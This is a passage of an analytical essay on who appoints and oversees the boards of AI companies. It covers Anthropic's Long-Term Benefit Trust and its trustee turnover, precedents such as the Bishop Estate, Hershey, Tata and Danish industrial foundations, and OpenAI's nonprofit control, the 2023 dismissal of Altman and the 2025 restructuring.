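The employee vote is faster and easier to use, so it protects better against bad trustees but is also more likely to be used against good ones. A captured Trust would need its designated director to control the board, and the committee and employees could deny it that control. They could do the same to honest trustees trying to stop a release. The committee does not have to show that the trustees have done anything wrong, so the outcome depends on what the staff believe about the model and how much they trust their executives.

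Anthropic could narrow the rule without giving up the protection. It could keep founders and executives off the nominating committee when it considers the designated director, or let the trustees suspend that director's vote on a release until the employees have voted.

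## Who chooses the trustees

If trustees appoint a company's directors, someone must still appoint the trustees. Anthropic's Trust has five places, so whoever can choose three trustees can largely decide who fills four of the company's seven board seats. The power to choose trustees could belong to the company, the sitting trustees, a court, a public official, outside institutions or some mixture of these.

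### How Anthropic does it

Anthropic chose the first five trustees. Its board searched for a year and, the company said in 2023, wanted people with "strong character" who understood AI's risks and its effects on society. Somebody has to make the first choice, and a company at least knows what the job involves and can keep out people who don't take it seriously. But the trustees are there to check the company, and it can pick people who will never challenge it without anyone outside being able to prove that it did.

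Since then the sitting trustees have elected new ones, which makes the Trust a self-perpetuating board. Morley and colleagues compare it to the board of a nonprofit hospital. This method protects against investors, executives and politicians, none of whom can install a trustee. But it can fail gradually, because people tend to choose successors who resemble them. A group that has lost interest in its purpose will probably recruit others who don't care much about it either, and no voters can remove them.

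Anthropic has kept some influence over the choice. The trustees must consult its directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, but don't have to follow them. Richard Fontaine, who joined in 2025, mentioned conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei in Anthropic's announcement. It's normal for a trustee to meet the people who run the company before joining. But if the trustees routinely drop anyone the chief executive dislikes, the chief executive effectively has a veto, and outsiders wouldn't know because nobody announces rejected candidates.

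Trustees serve one-year terms. Morley and colleagues say this is meant to make trustees re-evaluate each other often, and it does let them replace an idle colleague without a dispute. But a dissenter also risks losing their seat every year. When the Trust had four members in October 2026, two of them could probably have removed a third by refusing to renew their term, if that trustee did not vote. With staggered five-year terms, one trustee would come up for renewal each year, and a hostile group would need much longer to remove its critics.

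If the duty to consult also covers renewals, the chief executive can comment on every trustee every year. Before the listing, loops noted that the trust agreement might contain further rules on how trustees are chosen.

### Nine trustees in three years

Nine people had served by late October 2026.

| Trustee | Background | Service | Reason for leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 to present | Still serving |
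| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research organization | 2023 to December 2023 | To avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 to April 2024 | To become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a development charity | 2023 to January 2026 | Term ended |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, later head of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 to January 2026 | Term ended |
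| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security; formerly at the National Security Council and State Department | 2025 to present | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice; head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January to August 2026 | To become an Anthropic executive |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 to present | Still serving |
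| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist and former dean of science | October 2026 to present | Still serving |

Shah is the only remaining trustee whom the company chose. The Trust has often been short of trustees. It had three for about a year after Christiano left, and again between August and October 2026. With three trustees, two people made a majority, which is a small number for a body that appoints most of the board of a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

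Matheny and Christiano left for good reasons. Matheny's employer, RAND, advises governments on AI policy, and Christiano could hardly help oversee an AI company while testing its models for the government. But their departures show how hard it is to keep independent experts on such a body, because governments, research institutes and AI companies want to hire the people who know most about dangerous AI.

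Cuéllar's departure is more troubling. When he joined the Trust in January, Anthropic (2026) said he planned to leave Carnegie in July and return to Stanford University. On August 4, the company named him its first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026). During his roughly six and a half months as a trustee, the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan and, apparently, Chris Liddell to the board. Cuéllar therefore helped choose directors who supervise the management team he later joined.

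The Stanford plan suggests that the job at Anthropic came up late, and there is no evidence that it affected his choices as a trustee. But his move shows later trustees that they might get a senior job at the company, and those who want one have a reason to stay on good terms with the people who could offer it. Trustees' lack of a financial stake is a weaker safeguard if they can acquire one as soon as they resign.

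### Pay, staff and later jobs

When Bernanke joined, Anthropic said that trustees own no equity in the company, do not share in its profits and are paid only for their time and service, but it did not say how much. The amount matters because very low pay gives trustees little reason to spend more than a few hours a month on the job, while very high pay may make them afraid of losing their seats, particularly when those seats come up for renewal every year.

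Anthropic's announcements of new trustees do not mention a waiting period before a trustee can work for the company. Whatever rule existed in August 2026 did not prevent Cuéllar's move. A ban of two or three years would be an easy improvement, and the trustees could adopt one themselves by asking each new member to promise publicly to follow it. The ban would deter some good candidates, but probably not people who have already retired, such as a former central banker.

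The trustees' staff may matter more than either. Shah and Fontaine run organizations and Stubbs is a professor, so none of them can follow Anthropic's research closely. Their agreement with Anthropic lets the trustees ask for company resources as well as information, but an employee on loan would still depend on Anthropic for a salary and, usually, valuable stock. Fontaine spoke of talking to "the LTBT team" before joining, which may mean the other trustees rather than any staff.

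Critics of the Trust have suggested that it hire its own full-time staff and that a researcher from Anthropic's alignment team, which studies whether models do what people intend, report directly to the trustees. Ideally, the Trust would employ this researcher, who would own no Anthropic stock and whom Anthropic could not fire. Some critics also want at least one trustee to work full time. These measures would cost little for a company of Anthropic's size, and they would let the trustees hear about a dangerous model from someone who doesn't need the chief executive's approval.

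### Whether trustees need to understand AI

According to Anthropic's October prospectus, the Trust is meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, the same four fields the company listed in 2023. None of the four trustees in office that month had made a career in AI safety, which fits Mowshowitz's complaint that the Trust is not an AI safety body.

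The trustees' defenders can reply that choosing directors depends more on judging people than on understanding neural networks. Hospital trustees don't need to be surgeons. Someone who has led large institutions has probably hired, promoted and dismissed many senior people, and seen which of them gave way under pressure. Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, when he had to make major decisions quickly and with poor information. Stubbs was on one of the teams that discovered the universe's accelerating expansion, and Kahn reports that Daniela Amodei praised him for following evidence that contradicted his field's prevailing view. He also serves on JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense and technology.

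People without technical training can still worry about the dangers of AI. Bernanke, for example, endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone.

The reply works better for appointing directors than for removing them. Suppose Anthropic's tests suggest that a new model might help someone make a biological weapon, management thinks the safeguards are good enough, and the directors the Trust appointed agree to a release. The trustees then have to judge whether those directors' decision was reasonable or reckless. Character helps them little with this, because they have to understand what the tests measured and how often the safeguards failed, or know whom to believe about it.

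A trust could leave this knowledge to the directors, but the three Trust directors in office in October 2026 were not AI specialists either. At least one trustee or director has to have the expertise. One trustee with a background in AI safety would probably be enough, since they could explain the problem to the others and notice when a briefing left something out.

### When judges choose: the Bishop Estate

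Having a court choose the trustees seems a promising way to keep companies from picking friendly trustees and trustees from picking their friends. Judges have no stake in the company and are used to weighing evidence about people. Hawaii tried something similar for more than a century.

Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop, who died in 1884, left her land in trust to support the Kamehameha Schools. Her will directed the justices of Hawaii's Supreme Court to fill vacancies among the five trustees, which they did as individuals and not as a court. By the 1990s the Bishop Estate was worth billions of dollars, the trustees earned more than $800,000 a year each, and the seats had become political prizes. The board included a former president of the state senate and a former speaker of the state house.

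The trustees mixed their own business interests with the estate's. One of them, Lokelani Lindsey, interfered so heavily in running the schools that students, teachers and alumni protested in 1997. That August, five prominent local figures, including a federal judge, published the essay "Broken Trust" in the *Honolulu Star-Bulletin*. The essay accused the trustees of mismanagement and criticized how the justices had chosen them.

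Choosing trustees had also compromised the court, because the justices might have to hear lawsuits against trustees they had appointed. Four of the five justices announced in December 1997 that they would stop making appointments.

The state attorney general, Margery Bronster, investigated, and the federal tax authority threatened to end the estate's tax exemption unless the trustees left. In May 1999 state judges removed Lindsey permanently and three others temporarily, while the fifth trustee offered to resign. By the end of the year all five had left for good. Hawaii's probate court, which supervises trusts, now appoints the trustees after a committee screens the candidates. The correction worked, but it took more than two years from the first protests, and Bronster lost her post over it when the state senate refused her a second term in April 1999.

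A court could still appoint trustees for an AI company if different judges heard disputes about them, a public process produced the candidates and the pay was modest. Hawaii's justices appointed the Bishop trustees without any of these safeguards. Slow removal would still be a problem, since an AI company could train and release several models in the time it took to remove those trustees.

### When a public official steps in: Hershey

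A public official who appoints trustees answers to voters, which gives the public a say it lacks when a company or a self-perpetuating board chooses them. But the official may also act with the next election in mind. Pennsylvania's attorney general did not appoint the trustees who controlled the Hershey chocolate company, but he could take them to court. In 2002, while running for governor, he won an injunction that halted their attempt to sell the company.

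Milton Hershey left control of his company to a trust that supports a school for disadvantaged children, and the trustees chose their own successors. In 2002 the 17-member board controlled about 77% of the company's votes, and more than half of the trust's money was in Hershey stock. The trustees decided to sell the company to spread the risk. This was ordinary financial prudence, and they said the attorney general's office had encouraged them to diversify.

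When the plan became public in July, people in Hershey protested, including workers who feared for their jobs and former pupils. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to block any sale, and a judge did so temporarily on September 4. Two weeks later the trustees voted ten to seven to reject an offer of about $12.5 billion from the chewing gum company Wrigley. Most of the trustees left the board within months, under pressure from Fisher, and the state passed a law that gave its attorney general more say over such sales.

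People still disagree about what failed. The town blamed a closed board for nearly selling its main employer without asking anyone. The law scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff took the other side. The trust existed to help needy children, who could not vote for governor, and the scholars' 2008 study of Hershey's share price estimated that Fisher's intervention left the trust roughly $850 million worse off.

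Fisher did act fast. The sale collapsed less than eight weeks after the news of it broke, which is fast enough to affect an AI release that the company has announced in advance. But an official with this power could force a release as easily as stop one. If trustees backed a long halt that led to job losses or annoyed the government, an ambitious politician might win support by attacking them, and one who appointed the trustees wouldn't need to go to court to force a release.

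### When trustees fall out: Tata

The Tata Trusts, a group of Indian charities, own about two-thirds of Tata Sons, the holding company of one of India's largest business groups. The trusts nominate some of Tata Sons' directors, who can block major decisions. As at Anthropic, the sitting trustees choose new trustees and vote on renewing one another's terms.

For decades the trustees mostly deferred to Ratan Tata, who led the trusts until his death in October 2024. His half-brother Noel Tata succeeded him as chairman, and within a year the trustees had split. In September 2025 four of them refused to support another term for their fellow trustee Vijay Singh as one of the trusts' directors at Tata Sons. They wanted to nominate Mehli Mistry, one of the four, but Noel Tata's side blocked that. The four had also complained that the directors representing the trusts told them too little about what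 the board was doing.

In October senior Indian ministers met leading figures from the group, because a long dispute at a company of that size could hurt the whole economy. Later that month Mistry's own term as a trustee ran out, and Noel Tata, Singh and another trustee voted against renewing it. Mistry prepared to contest the decision before the state's charity regulator but stepped aside in early November.

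No outside body decided which group of trustees was right. One side dealt with the split by using a renewal vote to remove its leading opponent. The law did limit how long trustees could stay. The state of Maharashtra had just restricted lifetime trusteeships, and one of the main trusts cut the lifetime term it had recently given Venu Srinivasan, an ally of Noel Tata, to three years.

This is the most useful of the three cases for judging Anthropic's Trust. A self-perpetuating board can appear united for years because its members all respect one person, and its rules are first seriously tested when that person is gone. Members can then use renewal votes against each other, and every trustee at Anthropic faces such a vote each year. In a dispute over a dangerous model, the majority could simply wait for the dissenters' terms to run out.

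### Outside institutions and mixtures

Universities, scientific academies or professional bodies could each name a trustee. An executive who wanted to pack the Trust would then have to win over several organizations with different interests. But these institutions might choose someone famous and pay little attention afterwards, and some would have conflicts of interest. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026), Stubbs helped Harvard's largest faculty get access to AI models, including Claude, while he was its AI adviser. He left that role less than three weeks before joining the Trust. His conflict was small, but a university that relied on Claude would have a larger one if it named trustees every few years.

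At the news company Thomson Reuters, a committee of insiders and outsiders vets candidates for the separate body that holds a special share protecting the independence of Reuters journalism. The committee has included judges of the European Court of Human Rights and representatives of press associations, alongside people from the company and the body itself. The outsiders make it harder for the insiders, who know what the work requires, to choose their friends.

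Anthropic could do something similar by letting outside institutions appoint two of the Trust's five trustees for single terms of several years. The other three would keep a majority and could still act quickly and outvote the two outsiders on any director. But they could not drop the outsiders for objecting, and the chief executive would have no say in choosing them.

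## What foundation-controlled companies outside AI show

The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints all the trustees of the Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the brewer Carlsberg since 1882. It is an industrial foundation, a nonprofit that holds a controlling stake in a business. The foundation has no owners, so nobody can sell it or vote out its board to get a higher dividend. Foundations like this have been choosing company directors for more than a century, which makes them the best available evidence on appointers without private owners.

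*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) describes the usual arrangement. A founder near the end of their career gives a controlling block of shares to the foundation, and under Danish law can never take it back. The founder picks the foundation's first board, whose members generally choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. The foundation votes at the company's shareholder meetings like any other shareholder. Because it has most of the votes, it decides who fills the seats that shareholders elect. Employees may also elect some directors.

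A foundation's board members receive a fixed fee, which averages about $13,000 a year in Denmark, and rarely if ever own shares in the company. A state regulator can replace them for gross violations of the law or the foundation's charter, but not for running the company badly. Private parties generally can't sue them for mismanagement, so they are even harder to remove than Anthropic's trustees.

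Foundation-owned companies make up more than half the value of the Danish stock market and do over 30% of Danish business research and development, according to Thomsen (2026) in *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform?*, a review of the research written for the Carlsberg Foundation's 150th anniversary. Such companies are rare in the United States, where a 1969 tax law stopped most private foundations from holding more than 20% of a company's votes.

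### Whether these companies do worse

Most studies have found that foundation-owned companies do about as well as others, although standard economic theory predicts that they should do worse. The theory is that people who gain nothing from a company's profits, and can't lose their seats over its losses, have little reason to make its managers work hard. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, compared listed companies around the world from 2001 to 2020, matching each one controlled by a foundation with others of similar size in the same industry. The foundation-owned companies were at least as profitable, and investors valued them at least as highly.

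*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) is the main study of whether foundation-controlled companies also last longer. It covers 394 foundation-owned Danish companies and about 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012, excluding financial firms and very small companies.

| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |
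| Companies alive at 30 that were gone by 60 | 30% | 80% |
| Average share of assets financed by shareholders' own money | 52% | 42% |
| Average score on an index of long-term behavior, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The first row is a misleading comparison. A founder typically hands over the company when it is about 30 years old, so a company that fails after ten years never becomes foundation-owned. The second row partly corrects for this by including only companies that had already reached 30, and the gap is still large. But founders don't choose at random which companies to give away. A founder with a solid business and no suitable heir may set up a foundation, while one with a struggling business sells or closes it.

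"Survival" here also excludes companies that disappear in a merger, even if their shareholders got an excellent price and their products are still on sale. A foundation that refuses every offer will therefore look good on this measure whether or not refusing was wise. The evidence is still useful for AI companies, because investors can use a takeover to remove an inconvenient appointer, and foundations seem to be good at preventing takeovers.

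The advantage over family-owned companies is smaller. Foundation-owned companies were not significantly less likely than family-owned ones to close or merge, so much of the benefit may come from having a committed owner of any kind. Foundation-owned companies also kept their managers longer on average, but that difference disappeared after a year of losses.

All of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Steen Thomsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, is an author of every study described so far, and he warns in his own review that research on foundations amounts to less than 1% of the research on other kinds of owner. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) also disclosed in a correction, *Corrigendum*, that nine foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped fund the survival study. This is a reason to want more research by people with no connection to the foundations,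 though it doesn't make the results wrong.

### How close the foundation should be to the company

Some foundations are barely separate from the companies they control. The same people sit on both boards, meet in the same building and in effect supervise themselves. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) used "managerial distance" to mean the degree to which a foundation's identity is distinct from its company's. They expected some distance to help the foundation's board judge the company as an outside owner would.

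Their 2018 version tests this on 110 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. A foundation scored one point for each of five features: sharing no more than two board members with the company, having outside investors in the company, controlling more than one company, keeping a separate office and having a broad charitable purpose. Return on assets (yearly profit before interest and tax, as a share of what the company owns) was about 1.1 percentage points higher for each extra point. The average return was only 5%, so this is a big difference.

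The number of people who sit on both the foundation's board and the company's seems to matter most for Anthropic. Companies that shared no more than two board members with their foundation earned 6.4% on their assets, compared with 3.8% for the rest. Companies that shared one or two did best, while those that shared none did worse than average. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that one or two shared members keep a foundation informed while leaving it independent.

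In October 2026, none of Anthropic's four trustees sat on the company's board, so the Trust resembles the foundations whose members don't sit on their companies' boards. Making one trustee a director would be an easy way to tell the others what the board is discussing. But that trustee would also take on a director's duties to the company and its shareholders, and perhaps feel some loyalty to colleagues on the board, so one trustee on the board is probably enough.

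More distant foundations also changed chief executives more often. Each extra point of distance multiplied the odds of a new chief executive in a given year by about 1.6, and the effect appeared stronger at companies that were doing badly. The data don't separate dismissals from retirements. This is still the study's most relevant finding for AI safety, because a body that is unwilling to replace a failing chief executive is unlikely to confront a successful one over a dangerous model.

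There is a decent argument that distance causes some of the difference in profits. The founders' families and friendships seem to have shaped many of these boards more or less by accident. Among 84 of the companies, the distance score in 1998 predicted profits in 2003–2008, while profits in 1998 did not predict a higher score later. But a profitable company can also more easily afford outside directors and a separate office for its foundation. The link was no longer significant when the researchers compared each company only with itself over time, although the scores changed so little in five years that this test was unlikely to detect one. Hansmann and Thomsen think the gap between 6.4% and 3.8% is too large to be caused by the boards alone.

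Companies whose foundation employed its own chief executive were less profitable than the others, which complicates the case for giving Anthropic's Trust its own full-time staff. One possible reason is that a person who works full-time on the company's affairs comes to identify with the company. Lower profits wouldn't by themselves mean that a trust meant to restrain a company had failed, but staff taking the company's side would. This is a reason to choose the Trust's staff carefully and perhaps rotate them, rather than to leave part-time trustees without any.

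### Novo Nordisk in 2025

The drug company Novo Nordisk shows how fast a foundation can act. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owned just over a quarter of the shares but had more than 70% of the votes. By 2025, sales of the weight-loss drug Wegovy were disappointing and the share price had fallen. The company named a new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, who took over in August and announced a large restructuring in September.

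The foundation then sought to change the board, and Novo Nordisk (2025) announced on October 21 that the two had failed to agree on the board's future members. The board had proposed adding some new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted a much bigger change. The chair, Helge Lund, cited the foundation's majority of the votes when he explained why the board had called a special shareholder meeting. Lund and six of the other seven directors elected by shareholders said they would not stand again. The remaining one, Kasim Kutay, ran the foundation's investment company.

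The meeting took place 24 days later, on November 14. According to Asianet Newsable, the foundation held 77% of the votes there, so nobody else could change the result. Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote* (2025) reports that Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained and the Californian teachers' pension fund voted against the foundation's candidates. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had been the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016, also became the company's chair.

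The foundation wanted different directors and got them in less than a month, against the wishes of the existing board and some large investors. Nobody had accused the departing directors of misconduct. An appointer with a secure majority can therefore act quickly enough to affect a planned AI release, even at a listed company under public scrutiny. Anthropic's trustees could remove most of their directors even faster.

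But the foundation used this power to make the company move faster. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said the new chair would help management with "regaining the company's growth momentum", and that the company's "fast-moving environment" made it unwise to wait for the annual meeting in March. An AI company's trustees could give the same reasons for replacing directors who were holding back a model while a rival took the company's customers.

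The foundation had good reasons to care about sales despite its independence from investors. Its wealth, and so the money it can give to medical research and other causes, depends heavily on Novo Nordisk. Charters also commonly require foundations to put the company first. The charter of the Hempel Foundation, which owns a paint company, puts the continuation and development of the business ahead of charitable work, and Hansmann and Thomsen describe this as typical.

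Sørensen's two positions also made the foundation less independent of the company. If the new strategy fails, he will lead the foundation's review of a board he chairs. He intends to stay for only two or three years, and part of his job is to find a successor, which limits the problem.

### Bosch and votes without money

Bosch, the German maker of car parts, tools and appliances, separates votes from capital more completely. A charity, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, owns more than 90% of the capital but has no votes. A partnership of about ten people, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, has more than 90% of the votes and almost none of the capital. The company has had this structure since 1964.

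Of the well-known foundation-controlled companies, Bosch is the closest match to Anthropic. If Bosch loses money, the charity has less to give away, but the partners who vote lose almost nothing as owners. Anthropic's trustees similarly have little to lose as owners when they vote the Class T share. The Novo Nordisk Foundation both votes and depends on the company's profits. Bosch shows that people with votes and almost no economic stake can oversee a huge industrial company for decades without ruining it.

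The partners are quite different from Anthropic's trustees, though. They include current and former Bosch insiders as well as outside business leaders. The last two chairs of Bosch's supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses its top managers, both came from the company's senior management and led the partnership. They know the business far better than Anthropic's trustees know AI, but they are also more likely to sympathize with the managers they supervise.

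Bosch's partners also face less opposition. Employees elect half of the supervisory board, as German law requires at large companies, but the shareholders' side supplies the chair, who can break ties. Unlike Anthropic, Bosch has no founder's share that fills the other seats. Bosch itself has no publicly traded shares, so outside investors can't sell in protest when the partners make an expensive decision. The partners' long, quiet record under those conditions is weak evidence of how Anthropic's trustees would behave if their decision cut the company's value by a third.

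### Growth and harm to outsiders

Most foundation-owned companies are established businesses that pay for much of their own growth. Foundations dislike issuing new shares because that can dilute their control, and they tend to avoid heavy borrowing. Thomsen's review names limited access to shareholders' money as the model's main weakness, and cites research that found slower sales growth among foundation-owned companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. A brewery can operate within these limits, but an AI company that needs tens of billions of dollars for computing has to keep raising money from investors, who can ask for concessions in return.

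The evidence is mixed on whether a stock market listing helps foundation-owned companies. In the Danish data, companies with some publicly traded shares were more profitable, perhaps because the foundation can use the share price to judge how the company is doing. In their international study, Schröder and Thomsen found that privately held foundation-owned companies invested more and earned more than listed ones, and they suggest that outside shareholders push for short-term profits. Their result is more worrying for Anthropic, which now has outside shareholders.

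There is much less evidence on whether foundations restrain companies from harming other people. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a study of 28 countries in which foundation-owned companies scored about eight points higher on environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. According to Thomsen's review, they also seem more likely to keep up their ESG work during economic crises, which is encouraging for the test of commercial pressure. But ESG ratings depend mostly on policies and reporting on many ordinary matters, so a company can score well without ever having given up a major product for being too dangerous.

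Bosch did badly in a harder test. It supplied engine-control software that carmakers, including Volkswagen, used to cheat on diesel emissions tests, and in 2019 German prosecutors fined it €90 million for negligent supervision. The people who breathed the extra exhaust had no vote at Bosch. The partners could dismiss everyone responsible, but there is no sign that they knew about the software, so this power didn't help.

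Denmark's foundation-owned banks did worse. From 1988, a new law let savings associations become listed companies controlled by foundations. Of the 17 that did so, only six survived to 2009, and some of the failures in the 2008 financial crisis followed excessive risk-taking. Critics partly blamed the foundations' directors for poor monitoring. Many banks with ordinary shareholders also failed in that crisis, and these foundations had no admired founder whose work they felt bound to protect. But the law also required more than half of each foundation's board to sit on the bank's board, so the directors responsible for monitoring the bank's risks were largely those who had approved them. Parliament dropped that requirement in 2011.

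## How a nonprofit parent appoints OpenAI's board

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company that makes ChatGPT, and most of the Foundation's board members also sit on the company's board. The two boards overlap more than Denmark once required at its foundation-owned banks. OpenAI adopted this arrangement in October 2025. Before that, a single board ran both the charity and its business. It dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, then agreed to reinstate him.

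### One board for a charity and a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit had no shareholders, so its directors chose their own successors.

By 2019 OpenAI needed far more money than donors would give, so it created a subsidiary that could take investment. The subsidiary capped investors' profits, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Investors could not elect any directors. The subsidiary's operating agreement included a warning that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation."

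OpenAI's nonprofit had about as much control over the business as a nonprofit can have, and no shareholder vote could remove its directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, describes the nonprofit as having management-level control of the business, with its mission ranking above profit in every decision. Microsoft, the largest investor, had rights to OpenAI's technology, but not to AGI.

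### Five days in November 2023

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left during the year, and the remaining six reportedly could not agree on replacements. Four of the six voted to dismiss Altman on November 17, but four votes would not have been a majority on a board of nine.

| Director | Main role | Vote on dismissal | After the settlement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Excluded | Chief executive again, without a board seat until March 2024 |
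| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chair of the board | Excluded | President again, without a board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | For | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | For | Stayed on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | For | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | AI policy researcher at Georgetown University | For | Left the board |

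The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, and the directors added almost nothing in public. The next day OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices.

Their reasons came out much later. In 2024 Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, had not told it that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had left the directors to learn about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of its evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

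Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. Investors pressed for Altman's return. Some considered suing, according to a Reuters story that Not For Private Gain cites, but their case would have been weak because the directors owed their duties to the mission. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team.

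On November 20 employees published a letter threatening to follow them. More than 500 of the roughly 770 employees signed at first, and eventually more than 700 did. They demanded that the board reinstate Altman and Brockman and then resign, and said that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

The two sides reached a settlement late on November 21. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became its chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale finished the investigation and concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion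 but that Altman's conduct had not required his dismissal. Altman rejoined the board that month, along with three new directors.

### Why a valid decision failed

The directors gave up their seats because they would otherwise have controlled a company with almost no staff. No court or regulator had reversed the board's decision, and no shareholders had voted on it.

The directors had given the staff very little reason to support them, perhaps because they feared a lawsuit or wanted to protect the managers who had complained about Altman. An employee who cared about safety and had doubts about Altman could not tell from one vague sentence whether the directors had found something serious. Most of the staff knew Altman and had barely met the outside directors.

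The board had no reliable successor ready either. It made Murati interim chief executive, and within two days she was working to bring Altman back. It then hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, who had no history at OpenAI and reportedly threatened to leave unless the directors could document their reasons for firing Altman. Finding a successor inside the company beforehand would have been risky, because a leak would have given Altman time to organize against the board. The directors kept their plan secret to preserve surprise, so they had no allies when they acted.

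The employees' threat to leave together probably mattered most. Such a threat is usually hard to carry out because several hundred people need new jobs at once and have to leave their work behind, but Microsoft had the money to hire them all and rights to much of OpenAI's technology. Many of the staff were also waiting to sell shares, so they had money to lose. If they had left, they would have built similar models at an ordinary company with no nonprofit above it. A director loyal to the mission could reasonably have thought that worse than reinstating Altman.

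A full explanation and a respected successor might have persuaded enough employees to stay. More legal powers would not have helped, because the directors already had nearly every power company law could give them.

### What the attorneys general required in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would work on health care, education and science. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had already opened a review. The attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

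After pressure from Jennings and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control. The two attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead that October on conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and its business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with its own board.

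| | 2019 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who directs the business | The nonprofit's board | A company board that the Foundation appoints |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | 26% at closing, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough |
| Decisions in which the mission outranks profit | All | Those about safety and security |
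| Who can remove directors | The nonprofit's board | The Foundation, or shareholders with two-thirds of the vote |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right |

Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company at closing, which Fortune (2025) valued at about $135 billion. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Their shares do not let them appoint directors. That power belongs only to the Foundation, through shares called Class N. (Anthropic also has Class N shares, but those carry no ordinary votes.)

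The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or issue more Class N shares. With some exceptions, it also needs approval to create other shares with voting rights in director elections. OpenAI can therefore raise money from investors without giving them the power to choose its board.

Shareholders have a limited power to remove directors. Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter allows a two-thirds vote to dismiss a director, but shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the others need about 90% of the remaining shares, which they could not reach without Microsoft at the October 2025 stakes. The Foundation would also choose the replacements, so shareholders could remove a director who cost them money but could not install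 one who would do as they wished.

The Foundation can also give up its Class N shares if its own board decides to. It must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new company mission or a material reduction in the rights of those shares. The notice requirement doesn't give the attorney general a veto, but three weeks is enough time to ask a court to intervene, and the office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. Senior company executives must also be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.

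The attorneys general also required OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, instead of balancing it against other interests as directors of a public benefit corporation usually must. A director who votes to hold back a profitable model on safety grounds doesn't have to show that they gave shareholders' interests any weight.

### The committee that can halt a release

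The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can block the release of a model even when it meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Altman or a substitute normally decides whether to release a model, so the committee can overrule the chief executive without dismissing anyone. The committee also reviews how the company develops models and can require other safety measures. Under California's terms, the company has to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over actions related to safety and security.

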